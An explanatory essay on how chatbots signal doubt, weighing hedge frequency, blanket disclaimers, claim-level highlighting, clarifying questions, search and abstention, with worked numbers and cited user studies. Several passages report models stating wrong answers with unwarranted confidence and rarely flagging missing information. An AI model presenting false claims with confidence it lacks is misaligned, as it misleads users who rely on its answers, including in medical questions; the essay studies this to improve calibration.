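A developer who wants users to take hedges seriously has to decide how many to include. An extra hedge may help a user catch an error, but it also takes time to read, and users could learn to ignore all hedges if there are too many.

### How often to hedge

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. Under a cautious policy, it hedges 600 answers, including 90 of the wrong ones. Under a selective policy, it hedges 150, including 70 of the wrong ones. Here, a hedge counts as warranted if the answer is wrong.

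| | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Answers hedged | 600 | 150 |
| Right answers hedged | 510 | 80 |
| Share of hedges that are warranted | 15% | 47% |
| Errors left unmarked | 10 | 30 |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 2.5% | 3.5% |

If users checked every hedged answer, they would catch 20 more errors under the cautious policy but have to make 450 more checks. At two minutes each, the extra checks would take 15 hours, or 45 minutes for each extra error caught.

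But users probably won't check every hedged answer. Under the cautious policy, hedged answers are wrong 15% of the time, compared with 10% for answers in general, so a hedge gives users little reason to check. Under the selective policy, nearly half of hedged answers are wrong. A user with time for only 150 checks would catch 70 errors under the selective policy and about 22 under the cautious one. The cautious policy catches more errors only if its users check hedged answers at least 78% as often as users of the selective policy do.

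Evidence that people tire of hedges comes mostly from studies of other kinds of warning. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites research on computer security in which people paid less attention to frequent or vague warnings. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game recovered from early needless hedges, which suggests the opposite, but 50 rounds can't show the effect of months of needless hedges.

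There is better evidence that hedges have to appear on the answers that warrant doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 people judged recorded moves in a puzzle game. A human player described a puzzle piece, and an AI partner chose a piece that the human couldn't see. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's moves.

| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
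|---|---|---|
| Usual message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The researchers placed the hedges in the third row using their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which a real assistant wouldn't have. The model's own hedges, in the last row, fell on about half of all moves, and its uncertainty identified the wrong moves in this set no better than chance. Only about 36 of every 100 moves were right. Compared with the description alone, the model's hedges would therefore have led people to accept about four fewer wrong moves per 100 and seven fewer right ones. The description helped more than these hedges because it let people see the mistake for themselves.

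In ordinary answers, current models seem to hedge too little. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The questions were hard, and the figures imply that the models got about 44% of them wrong. This helps explain why 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, a higher share than under the selective policy. If the imaginary assistant hedged at the same rates, it would hedge about 25 of its 100 wrong answers and 100 of its 900 right ones. Only a fifth of its hedges would be on wrong answers, and 75 errors would carry no hedge.

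As models become more accurate, developers have to target hedges better to keep them worth reading. Suppose the selective assistant improves until it gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, but still hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. It would then hedge about 100 answers, of which only 14 would be wrong.

### Standing disclaimers

A notice under every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", amounts to hedging all 1,000 answers. It marks every error, but only 10% of the warnings are warranted. A specific hedge, such as "I'm not sure whether this dose is for the tablet or the liquid", can show users what to look up.

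The disclaimer costs the company almost nothing and leaves the user to find the errors. It can still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots make things up. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 82% of those who used chatbots knew about hallucinations. After seeing an example, one participant said that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. But people need to learn about hallucinations only once, so this benefit doesn't justify repeating the disclaimer under every answer.

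Direct evidence on disclaimers is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people read short paragraphs about finance, health and AI and rate from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and the differences weren't statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the ratings can't mean much. Some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The same could happen with chatbots, but these paragraphs were about AI systems and weren't chatbot answers.

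Specific warnings don't always change behaviour either. Elangovan and colleagues built a browser tool in which a second model checks each chatbot reply, highlights passages with problems such as overconfidence or a possible hallucination, and explains the concern. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in their behaviour.

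The tool normally uses a model from a different company, so it doesn't rely on the chatbot to assess its own answer. This requires running a second model on every reply and sharing the conversation with another company. The tool also reports when it finds no problems, which could make users less careful about errors it missed.

### Whole answers or single claims

Suppose a long answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The answer would contain at least one error nearly two times in three, which would justify a hedge on the whole answer. But the user would still have to check all 20 claims to find an average of one error.

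Marking individual claims as doubtful narrows where readers need to look for errors. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict. The system ranks these in a side panel, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and a simpler display, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, on another. Participants imagined they were preparing the answer for a teammate and could make only five checks.

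| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences except the one in accuracy were statistically significant. Both displays used the same method to estimate how doubtful each piece of text was, so the improvement probably came mainly from how U-Lens presented the doubt. The study can't show whether the ranking, the finer marking or the explanations helped most, because U-Lens changed all three at once. Eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive.

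The main drawback of U-Lens is that people may stop reading what it doesn't mark. Six participants worried that it fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems in unmarked text, which used up some of the time the system was meant to save.

The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers left out answers with almost no errors. With a more accurate model, more of the marks would probably fall on correct text. Mei and colleagues' participants could also spend all their time on the task, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer at work may not open a side panel.

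### Hedge, ask, search or abstain

A hedge is only one way to handle doubt, and the best response depends on where the doubt comes from.

| Response | Works best when | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The answer is useful even if unsure | Checking, or a missed warning | User |
| Ask a question | The request is ambiguous | An extra turn, and less checking later | User |
| Search | The answer is on record somewhere | Computation and delay | Company and user |
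| Abstain | A wrong answer would do more harm than a right one would do good | Lost right answers | User, and the company if users leave |

Models seldom ask for clarification. In the puzzle game, GPT-5 did so after about 17% of instructions and the newer GPT-5.5 after only 6%. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out essential information, such as whom or what they were about. When models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers.

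Stating the assumption behind an answer is often a good compromise. If a chatbot says "For an adult, the usual dose is 5 mg", a parent asking about a child can see at once that the dose may not apply, and everyone else avoids having to answer a clarifying question.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would arrive in two weeks, when they needed it within one.

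| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted good answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but didn't report more trust in it. They accepted 60% of flawed answers when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They may have assumed that an assistant that asked about installation had dealt with everything related to it.

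Part of the rise in acceptance is harmless. The questions let the assistant match people's preferences, so people had fewer reasons to want changes. The researchers also planted the same number of flaws in both groups' answers, while in real use good questions should prevent some errors. At these acceptance rates, people would accept fewer flawed answers if asking questions reduced flaws by more than a quarter, because 39/52 = 0.75. An assistant that asks about preferences could also list the user's requirements beside its answer, so that unmet ones are easier to spot.

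Searching is often the best response to a question about a recorded fact, such as a drug dose. But the answer still needs checking, because the assistant may use a bad source or misreport a good one. Zheng and colleagues linked every answer to its sources, and people in both groups opened a link for fewer than half of the answers. If a search doesn't settle the question, the assistant can still hedge or abstain, and say what it looked for.

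Abstaining makes sense below the correctness threshold, but only if a hedged guess wouldn't help. For example, a nurse who needs to know a dose immediately would be better off with "I don't know" and the hospital pharmacy's phone number than with a hedged guess.

### Would users leave?

In The Conversation in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection to the earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper. Xing argued that users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service that handles millions of questions a day.

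Xing's prediction about users is plausible, but little data supports it. Xing mentions an anecdote about a different kind of product, an air-quality project in Salt Lake City where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty. The Chatbot Arena votes show a modest preference against answers that refuse or admit doubt, but someone can prefer one answer to another without giving up a chatbot.

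The 30% figure also depends on how sure the assistant must be to answer. Suppose the assistant that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right is well calibrated and abstains only when it is less than 50% sure. It would abstain on fewer than 200 questions, because 200 answers with less than a 50% chance of being right would contain more than the 100 errors it makes in total. With a 75% threshold, the limit would be 400, so the assistant could reach Xing's 30%.

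TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* reports that ChatGPT began to admit ignorance with GPT-5. ChatGPT is still a leading chatbot, so occasional admissions don't seem to have ruined it, but this is little evidence of what would happen if it admitted ignorance in 30% of its answers.

Errors can drive people away too. When Ryser and colleagues asked how hallucinations had affected people's trust in chatbots, 31% described a significant loss of trust, 20% a small one and 49% no change. The survey didn't track how many people stopped using a chatbot. A company has to compare the users it would lose by admitting doubt with those it would lose through confident mistakes. The first loss may be easier to see, because a user notices "I don't know" at once but may discover a mistake much later or never.

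One reply to Xing is that a chatbot can state doubt without seeming unsure of itself, for example by giving a probability. Gaertig and Simmons's experiments support this, though mostly for sports predictions and not for questions of fact.

Another reply is that some customers will pay for reliability. Xing accepts this for businesses where mistakes are very expensive, such as chip design. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* offers some indirect evidence. It lists "deep research", which gives cited answers from many sources, among the tools users may have depending on their plan. But customers may want deep research for its longer reports rather than its accuracy, so this doesn't show what they would pay for honest confidence.

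The objection about computation is correct for some methods. If the assistant generated 20 extra answers to each of 1,000 questions to see how often they agreed, it would produce 21,000 answers instead of 1,000. It could avoid most of this by first using a signal that takes little computation, such as the model's stated confidence, and generating extra answers only for the 150 most doubtful questions. The total would then be 4,000, or 1,150 with just one extra answer per doubtful question. However, the 30 errors that the first signal misses under the selective policy would get no further check.

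Whether the cost is worthwhile also depends on the use. As an invented example, suppose the extra answers cost 20 cents per question and catch 5 errors in every 100 questions. Catching each error then costs $4, which would be too much for a pub quiz but very little for a question about a drug dose. The company pays for the computation at first, while the user or a patient bears most of the harm from an error, so the company may spend too little unless customers demand more.

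### What leading chatbots show

In 2026, the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly relied on general warnings and links. In late October, OpenAI's page warned that "Confidence isn't reliability" and advised users to search the web and open the sources when accuracy matters. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users not to treat Claude as their only source and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. It adds that the original web pages may contain important context Claude left out. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

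None of these pages describes a confidence rating for individual answers. The models may still hedge in words, as their developers ask them to in written rules, but users have no separate rating to compare with the wording.

Google has offered something closer to U-Lens. In March 2026, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button that checked an answer's statements with Google Search. A green highlight meant that the search had found similar content. Orange meant that it had found either content that was probably different or nothing relevant, even though a statement that sources contradict is much more doubtful than one they don't mention. Users had to press the button themselves, which saved computation but gave no warning to those who suspected nothing.

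By October, Google's corresponding page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described only the links to sources and no longer mentioned double-checking. It didn't say whether Google had withdrawn the feature.

Links leave most of the checking to users, who have to suspect an error before they look for it. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude could state false information confidently, with no sign that it needed checking, and that turning on web search didn't reliably fix this.

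### One default for casual and medical use

In the example of the 1,000 answers, the cautious policy takes 45 minutes of checking for each extra error it catches. Few people would spend that long to avoid a mistake about a film, but many would to avoid a dangerous dose, so no single rate of hedging suits both kinds of question.

People who ask one chatbot both casual and serious questions may carry reading habits from one to the other. If they get used to skipping needless hedges on trivia, they may also skip an important one when they ask about a medicine. This is a good reason to hedge sparingly in casual conversation.

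High stakes shouldn't change how confident a chatbot says it is, but they should lead it to mention smaller doubts. For example, a chatbot that is 97% sure of a film title can simply give the title, but if it is equally sure of a drug dose, it should mention the doubt unless a search settles the matter.

If developers leave this adjustment to users, some won't make it. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 11% of participants described adapting their trust to the situation. One trusted answers completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be right. The questions were open-ended, so others may do the same without having mentioned it. But users can't adjust for a risk they haven't noticed, as when a harmless-looking question involves two medicines that shouldn't be taken together.

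A hospital knows who is using its AI and why, whereas the stakes of a question to a public chatbot are often unclear. *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, an article by DeBonis from the University of Colorado Anschutz, describes the work of Andrea Sikora, a critical-care pharmacist who studies how AI could help manage medication in intensive care. The article reports that language models don't admit ignorance by default, but that interventions can improve how well they recognise and express uncertainty.

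In intensive care, a missing hedge could harm a patient, while a needless one takes a busy pharmacist away from other patients. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions about drugs, with the same error and hedging rates as before. If each check takes two minutes, the cautious policy requires 20 hours of checking and the selective policy requires 5. The hospital could also use the cautious policy only for drugs where a small mistake is dangerous, and the selective policy for the rest. If 100 of the questions concern these dangerous drugs, and errors are spread evenly, the selective policy would leave about 3 of the 10 errors about them unmarked. The cautious policy would leave one unmarked and add 45 checks, or an hour and a half of work.

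Most hedges on the dangerous drugs would still be false alarms, so the plan works only if pharmacists keep checking the hedged answers. The hospital could count how often they do.
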